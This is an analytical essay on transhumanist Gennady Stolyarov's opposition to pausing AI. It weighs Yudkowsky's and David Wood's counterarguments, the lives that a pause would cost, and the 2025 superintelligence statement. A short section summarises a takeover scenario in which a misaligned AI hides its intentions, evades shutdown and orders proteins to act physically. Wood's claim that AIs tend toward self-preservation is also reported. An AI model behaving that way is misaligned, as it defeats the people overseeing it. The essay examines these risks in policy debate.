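Stolyarov's account of 2022 suggests that nuclear war, too, offers many chances to intervene. He calls 15 November 2022 the most existentially dangerous day in human history. A stray Ukrainian missile had killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and commentators who blamed Russia wanted NATO to invoke its mutual-defence clause. The Biden administration investigated first, and the crisis passed. The estimate he borrowed from Tegmark also involves a series of decisions, and at each one someone could choose to stop. Tegmark put the chance of a tactical nuclear strike at 30 per cent, of a forceful NATO response to it at 80 per cent, and of rapid escalation after that at 70 per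 cent, which multiply to 16.8 per cent.

The contrast Stolyarov wants to draw between nuclear weapons and AI is stronger after a launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. An AI system may go wrong over days or months, and its operators can usually disconnect it. This was a fair point about the AI systems of 2022.

But people can only intervene if they notice that something is wrong, and complexity can hide it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. Although they had plenty of opportunities to act, they cut the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Large AI models are harder to inspect than a reactor. Engineers design the training process, but that process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody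 can yet read a model's aims reliably from those numbers.

Speed is a bigger problem for Stolyarov, because he looks forward to the singularity around 2045, when AI would make technology change too fast for people to foresee. He ranks climate change low because it is slow, so by the same test he should rank AI higher as the singularity approaches. He could reply that people will have enhanced their own minds by then and will keep up. But enhancement would have to come before the most capable AI, and a pause in AI training would make that order more likely.

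### Intelligence and the wrong goals

A self-driving car with better software has fewer accidents because it pursues a goal its passengers share. Yudkowsky's objection concerns a system whose goals differ from those of the people around it. If it is intelligent enough, it will foresee that they may try to switch it off, and it will hide its intentions or act where they cannot stop it. He gives the example of an AI confined to the internet that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and so gains a way to act in the physical world. Nuclear weapons are destructive, but they do not try to get around their safety mechanisms.

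On this view, being "smart" makes a technology safer only if it has the right goals, and otherwise makes it more dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks developers do not know how to give an AI system the right goals and would not survive their first failure with a superhuman system.

The best reply on Stolyarov's behalf is that developers will not go straight from harmless systems to superhuman ones. They will see bad behaviour in weaker models first, learn to correct it, and use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add that nothing people observe before extinction could prove Yudkowsky's theory wrong. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that a shutdown would hurt. Their complaint is fair about extinction itself, but Yudkowsky's argument also implies that capable systems will sometimes evade controls to pursue aims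 nobody gave them, and people can test that.

If developers caught a system evading a control, Stolyarov could point out that they had noticed in time to correct it. Yudkowsky could reply that the control had been one of their chances to intervene, and that a less intelligent system would not have found a way around it. An absence of harm would not settle the question either, because a system may be harmless only because it is not yet very capable, and that protection weakens as systems improve.

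### What a six-month delay would cost

Stolyarov's other reason for opposing a pause is the number of people who die waiting for a cure for ageing. He has not compared this number with the risk of extinction, so the calculation below is not his, although it uses his figures.

Age-related causes kill about 100,000 people a day, or about 18 million in six months, which is 0.22 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI will lead to a cure for ageing, a six-month pause delays that cure by exactly six months, and only people now alive count, then the pause saves more lives than it loses, on average, when it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 0.22 percentage points.

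| Delay to the cure | Additional deaths from ageing | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 6 months | 18 million | 0.22 percentage points |
| 5 years | 183 million | 2.2 percentage points |
| 20 years | 730 million | 8.9 percentage points |

Whether a pause would save lives overall depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is right, a six-month pause has to remove only about a forty-fifth of the risk to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, even a pause that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved. Stolyarov's argument from ageing therefore depends on his claim that AI is much less dangerous than people like Ord believe.

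The assumptions behind the 0.22 figure mostly favour him. The 2023 letter would not have restricted specialised drug-discovery software, and clinical trials would have continued as usual. If a six-month pause in training large models had delayed a cure by one month, the pause would have needed to reduce extinction risk by only 0.04 percentage points. The threshold is similar if the delay is the full six months but the first treatments add ten years of life instead of centuries. The 18 million would then lose ten years each, and everyone alive would lose perhaps fifty in an extinction.

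Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further, to about 0.002 percentage points if there are a hundred future people for each person now alive. Two decades before the letter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of over ten million years. Stolyarov might answer that he cares more about actual people, who can die, than about possible ones. But he ended the 2022 essay by telling readers that their choices would affect the future of the whole universe. If that future is a reason to avoid nuclear war, it is equally a reason to avoid extinction by AI.

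His argument is much stronger against Yudkowsky's moratorium, because an indefinite delay could outlast everyone now alive. Those people would face a chance of dying early without the moratorium, or a near certainty of dying of old age with it, a fate Stolyarov has long tried to escape.

All these figures also assume that a pause makes extinction less likely. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, disputes this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023). She argues that supporters cannot count on a temporary pause spreading to the whole world, and that a partial one might be worse than none. She also opposes a global moratorium, because the world government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. That argument would suit Stolyarov, given his distrust of regulation. It counts most against Yudkowsky's plan, which involves tracking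 chips and using air strikes. A six-month pause that laboratories agreed among themselves would not need a world government, although the letter's signatories wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

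## Salons, a presidential campaign and the split among transhumanists (2023 to 2026)

Since the pause letter, much of Stolyarov's public work on AI has been hosting other people's discussions of it. His party, the U.S. Transhumanist Party, streams these Virtual Enlightenment Salons, usually on Sunday afternoons, and also releases them as a podcast, *Transhumanist Party Enlightenment Salon*. A guest or small panel typically talks with Stolyarov and other party officers for one to three hours, and viewers can ask questions. Of the ten podcast episodes dated between 18 January and 29 March 2026, two were mainly about AI, and four were about ageing research or cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

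At the January 2026 salon on AI, the mathematician Frederick Onwuka discussed what it would take for an AI system to become conscious, and how anyone could tell. The party needs an answer because its Bill of Rights protects lucid machines but includes no test for lucidity. Onwuka also described cures for major diseases and much longer lives as a great promise of AI. The party accompanied his talk with a piano sonata named after *Death is Wrong*. In February the guest was George Chanos, a former attorney general of Nevada, who spoke about the race between great powers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Like Stolyarov, he worries about hostile states, though people who want a pause also worry about this race.

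Stolyarov heard at least one guest talk about a pause. On 12 November 2023 he moderated a debate on whether all possible technologies will exist by 2030. David Patterson argued that they will, and that humanity will then settle into a stable state with its economic, social and political problems solved. David Wood, a British futurist and chair of the discussion group London Futurists, argued that technology could develop well beyond what anyone can now foresee. Timestamps published by the U.S. Transhumanist Party (2023) show that Wood spent about three minutes on pausing AI development. Because Stolyarov was moderating and not arguing a side, the debate shows that he was willing to have the subject discussed but is weak evidence of his own opinion.

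### The Economic Singularity

The British writer Calum Chace popularised the term Economic Singularity for the point at which automation leaves most people without paid work. On 28 January 2024, eight contributors to *Future Visions*, a book on the subject by a group called the OmniFuturists, presented their ideas at a salon. Wood spoke for 28 minutes, more than twice as long as anyone else, and then took a question on how close the Economic Singularity was. Art Ramon Garcia, the party's director of visual art, discussed whether artists could still earn a living after it. Stolyarov posted an announcement promising "a diverse array of political and economic perspectives", and the contributors did not present a joint programme.

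The party's remedy is a universal basic income. At the $1,000 a month Stolyarov suggested during the pandemic, paying all 260 million or so American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. A tax on wages could not pay for it if few people earned wages. The party's platform proposes a flat sales tax on purchases from large businesses, which would be a more reliable source of money because automated companies would still have to sell things. But $12,000 a year is less than the official 2024 American poverty line for a person living alone.

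Wood puts more emphasis on making necessities such as energy, food and health care abundant for everyone. Stolyarov hopes for this too, and his basic income proposal depends on it, because $1,000 a month is enough to live on only if prices fall a long way. People would still need an income if goods were cheap, because land in popular cities would stay scarce however many robots there were.

A basic income compensates people for automation without slowing it down. However, Congress would have to pass it before the jobs disappeared, and a slower pace would give Congress more time. Passing it did not look urgent in late 2025, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in a new benchmark, which included architecture, product design and video games. AI agents have improved a great deal since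 then, so the figure does not show how much time is left.

### A candidate with a chatbot for a campaign manager

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, party members chose Tom Ross as their 2024 presidential candidate, with 62 per cent of the votes cast. He picked Daniel Twedt as his running mate and did not get on the ballot in any state. Ross appointed an AI chatbot, which was ineligible to vote under the party's rules, as his campaign manager. He did so to demonstrate his commitment to AI governance, although the appointment was more an example of using AI than of governing it.

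The campaign's three main projects were the "Artisanal Intelligence", "Earthling" and "Extraterrestrial" initiatives. Ross and Twedt were not on stage for a minor-party debate in Las Vegas in July 2024, so the party held its own session two days later, where they answered the questions that the debate organisers had put to Chase Oliver, Jill Stein and Randall Terry. In the discussion afterwards, they spent about three minutes on how they would address the Economic Singularity and nearly four on the best way for AI to mature.

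Ross is not known to have proposed slowing AI down, which is consistent with Stolyarov's position. But Ross relied on the software more boldly than Stolyarov, who was wary of its limitations.

### Why transhumanists disagree about slowing AI

Ray Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity Stolyarov adopted, declined to sign the pause letter and explained why in a short statement. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion. He also expected that anyone who paused would fall behind companies and countries that did not, and he did not want to delay research in medicine, education and renewable energy. He accepted that safety was critical and wanted narrower measures.

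He was right to call the letter vague, because it did not define how to measure power. The worry about falling behind applies to nearly any safety rule that costs money, including the narrower ones he preferred, and is a reason to want everyone bound by the same rule.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and president of the transhumanist association Humanity+, thinks the existential risk from AI is low. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes such views largely to ignorance or rejection of AI safety research. It reports that researchers in that field put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent on average. Ignorance is a poor explanation in Goertzel's case, because he published a long reply to Yudkowsky's institute in 2010, arguing that nobody had shown that an AGI without proven safety would probably kill everyone. The 30 per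 cent average may be skewed upwards, since people who think the danger is negligible seldom choose a career studying it.

Yudkowsky is also a transhumanist. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to bring about superhuman AI sooner. After his nineteen-year-old brother died in 2004, he wrote about death as angrily as Stolyarov ever has. He changed his mind about AI when he concluded that a superhuman system would not be benevolent by default. He still wants people to become more intelligent and has suggested that they use the time gained by a halt to enhance themselves.

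Wood has even more in common with Stolyarov. He is executive director of Aubrey de Grey's Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on the repair treatments that *Death is Wrong* describes, and he joined a party salon in October 2023 to promote a declaration on ageing research. Yet he wants nobody to build an all-powerful AI until people can be sure how it would treat them. He argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because doing so makes it more likely to reach that goal. This is his reply to some optimists who expect machines to lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve, and it directly challenges Stolyarov's claim that "smart" technology will be safer.

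In *Bletchley Park*, Wood (2023) presents the first international AI Safety Summit as a chance to change course before AI "passes beyond our understanding". He made that argument in September, two months before the debate that Stolyarov moderated. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, an extract from Wood's book *The Singularity Principles*, distinguishes AGI from the narrow systems of the time, such as software that picks out promising drugs from thousands of molecules. Restrictions on AGI alone could therefore protect medical research that uses such software. The boundary is harder to draw now that general-purpose models do scientific work too.

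Wood and Yudkowsky want to defeat ageing as much as Stolyarov does, so valuing longer lives cannot by itself settle whether to slow AI. They disagree with him about how likely a catastrophe is and whether people could correct a powerful system after building it. Wood was still writing on the subject in October 2026, when *AGI and Social Coherence* (Wood, 2026) publicised a survey on how to make AGI more likely to strengthen social coherence by 2035.

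The sociologist James Hughes thinks the main issue is who controls the technology. He helped found the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published Stolyarov's early essays. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) rejects the belief that profit-driven progress corrects itself, and wants elected governments to regulate AI and share out its benefits as public goods. He criticizes technophobia on the left just as strongly. He argues that if progressives offer only stagnation while billionaires promise superintelligence and long lives, they give the billionaires "an ideological monopoly over hope".

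Hughes lists existential risk from AI among the dangers of the time but does not base his case mainly on it. He would presumably dislike a general halt but could accept a specific one that voters had chosen. Stolyarov shares Hughes's hopes for abundance but trusts regulators far less. The party had already lost a candidate over this disagreement in June 2020, when Johannon Ben Zion, its first nominee for that year's election, left because he considered his technoprogressive views incompatible with the party.

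Zoltan Istvan, who once ranked AI first among existential risks, entered the race for governor of California as a Democrat in 2025. He campaigned on a basic income, AI and putting robots in people's homes, but withdrew before the primary. Someone could support a basic income and household robots as ways of living with AI and still want to slow the most powerful systems.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

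In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new one-sentence demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

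The 2023 letter would have immediately stopped training of the next generation of models for at least six months. The 2025 statement would let companies train stronger models short of superintelligence, but it has no end date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not "even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. For a company that cannot meet that demand, the effect is the same as a ban. A developer may not know what a system can do until after training it, so a regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power used or test results from smaller models.

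The new wording may also be meant to avoid the old letter's reputation. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator thezvi regretted welcoming the 2023 letter because critics had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI.

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. In it, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5 per cent figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the 95 per cent include people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules. The 64 per cent figure is the better measure, and it is still a clear majority.

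Neither Stolyarov nor his party is known to have responded. Less than a month later, Robin Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, was the salon's guest. The U.S. Transhumanist Party's *Robin Hanson* (2025) describes a conversation about preventing civilisational decline, with radical life extension as a goal that could unite a society.

The prohibition's effect on Stolyarov's hopes for life extension depends on whether curing ageing requires superintelligence. The statement's supporters say they want AI tools for medicine, and if those tools are enough, the cure could arrive on schedule. If only a superintelligent system could find the cure, the delay might last decades and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. He would also have reason to distrust the condition about public buy-in. He has complained since 2014 that popular attitudes hold back life extension, and requiring strong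 public support might delay the technology for a long time.

### How many people he reaches

The party grew from 1,000 members in July 2018 to over 4,800 in January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Membership is free and open to people in any country, so the total is a poor guide to how many votes the party can win. More than ten times as many people signed the superintelligence statement.

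Stolyarov's YouTube channel had 4,400 subscribers and 725,000 views in April 2025, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Gennady Stolyarov II*. The salons have smaller audiences on Rumble, another video site, where most of the party's recordings from late 2023 drew fewer than 25 views. The debate between Wood and Patterson drew the most, with 795. The podcast had reached 202 episodes by 4 January 2026, according to KGRA Digital Broadcasting's *Transhumanist Party Enlightenment Salon* (2026). *Death is Wrong* brought Stolyarov coverage in *Slate*, *HuffPost* and *Vice*, while the Ross campaign was covered by smaller outlets such as Decrypt, which mainly reports on cryptocurrency. In March 2026 Pete Karas, a Green Party candidate for secretary of state in Wisconsin, appeared on the salon to seek the party's endorsement.

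National politicians have meanwhile begun to argue about transhumanism among the leaders of AI companies. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development and warning that lawmakers would step in if they did nothing. Two months later he attacked transhumanism in *The Atlantic* as an ideology of Silicon Valley's elite that aims to replace human beings with posthumans. The Russian news site Nakanune.RU summarised the article in *Сенатор США заявил об идеологии трансгуманизма у руководства ИИ-гигантов* (2026). The people Sanders attacked run the largest AI companies and can speed up or slow down AI in a way that Stolyarov cannot.
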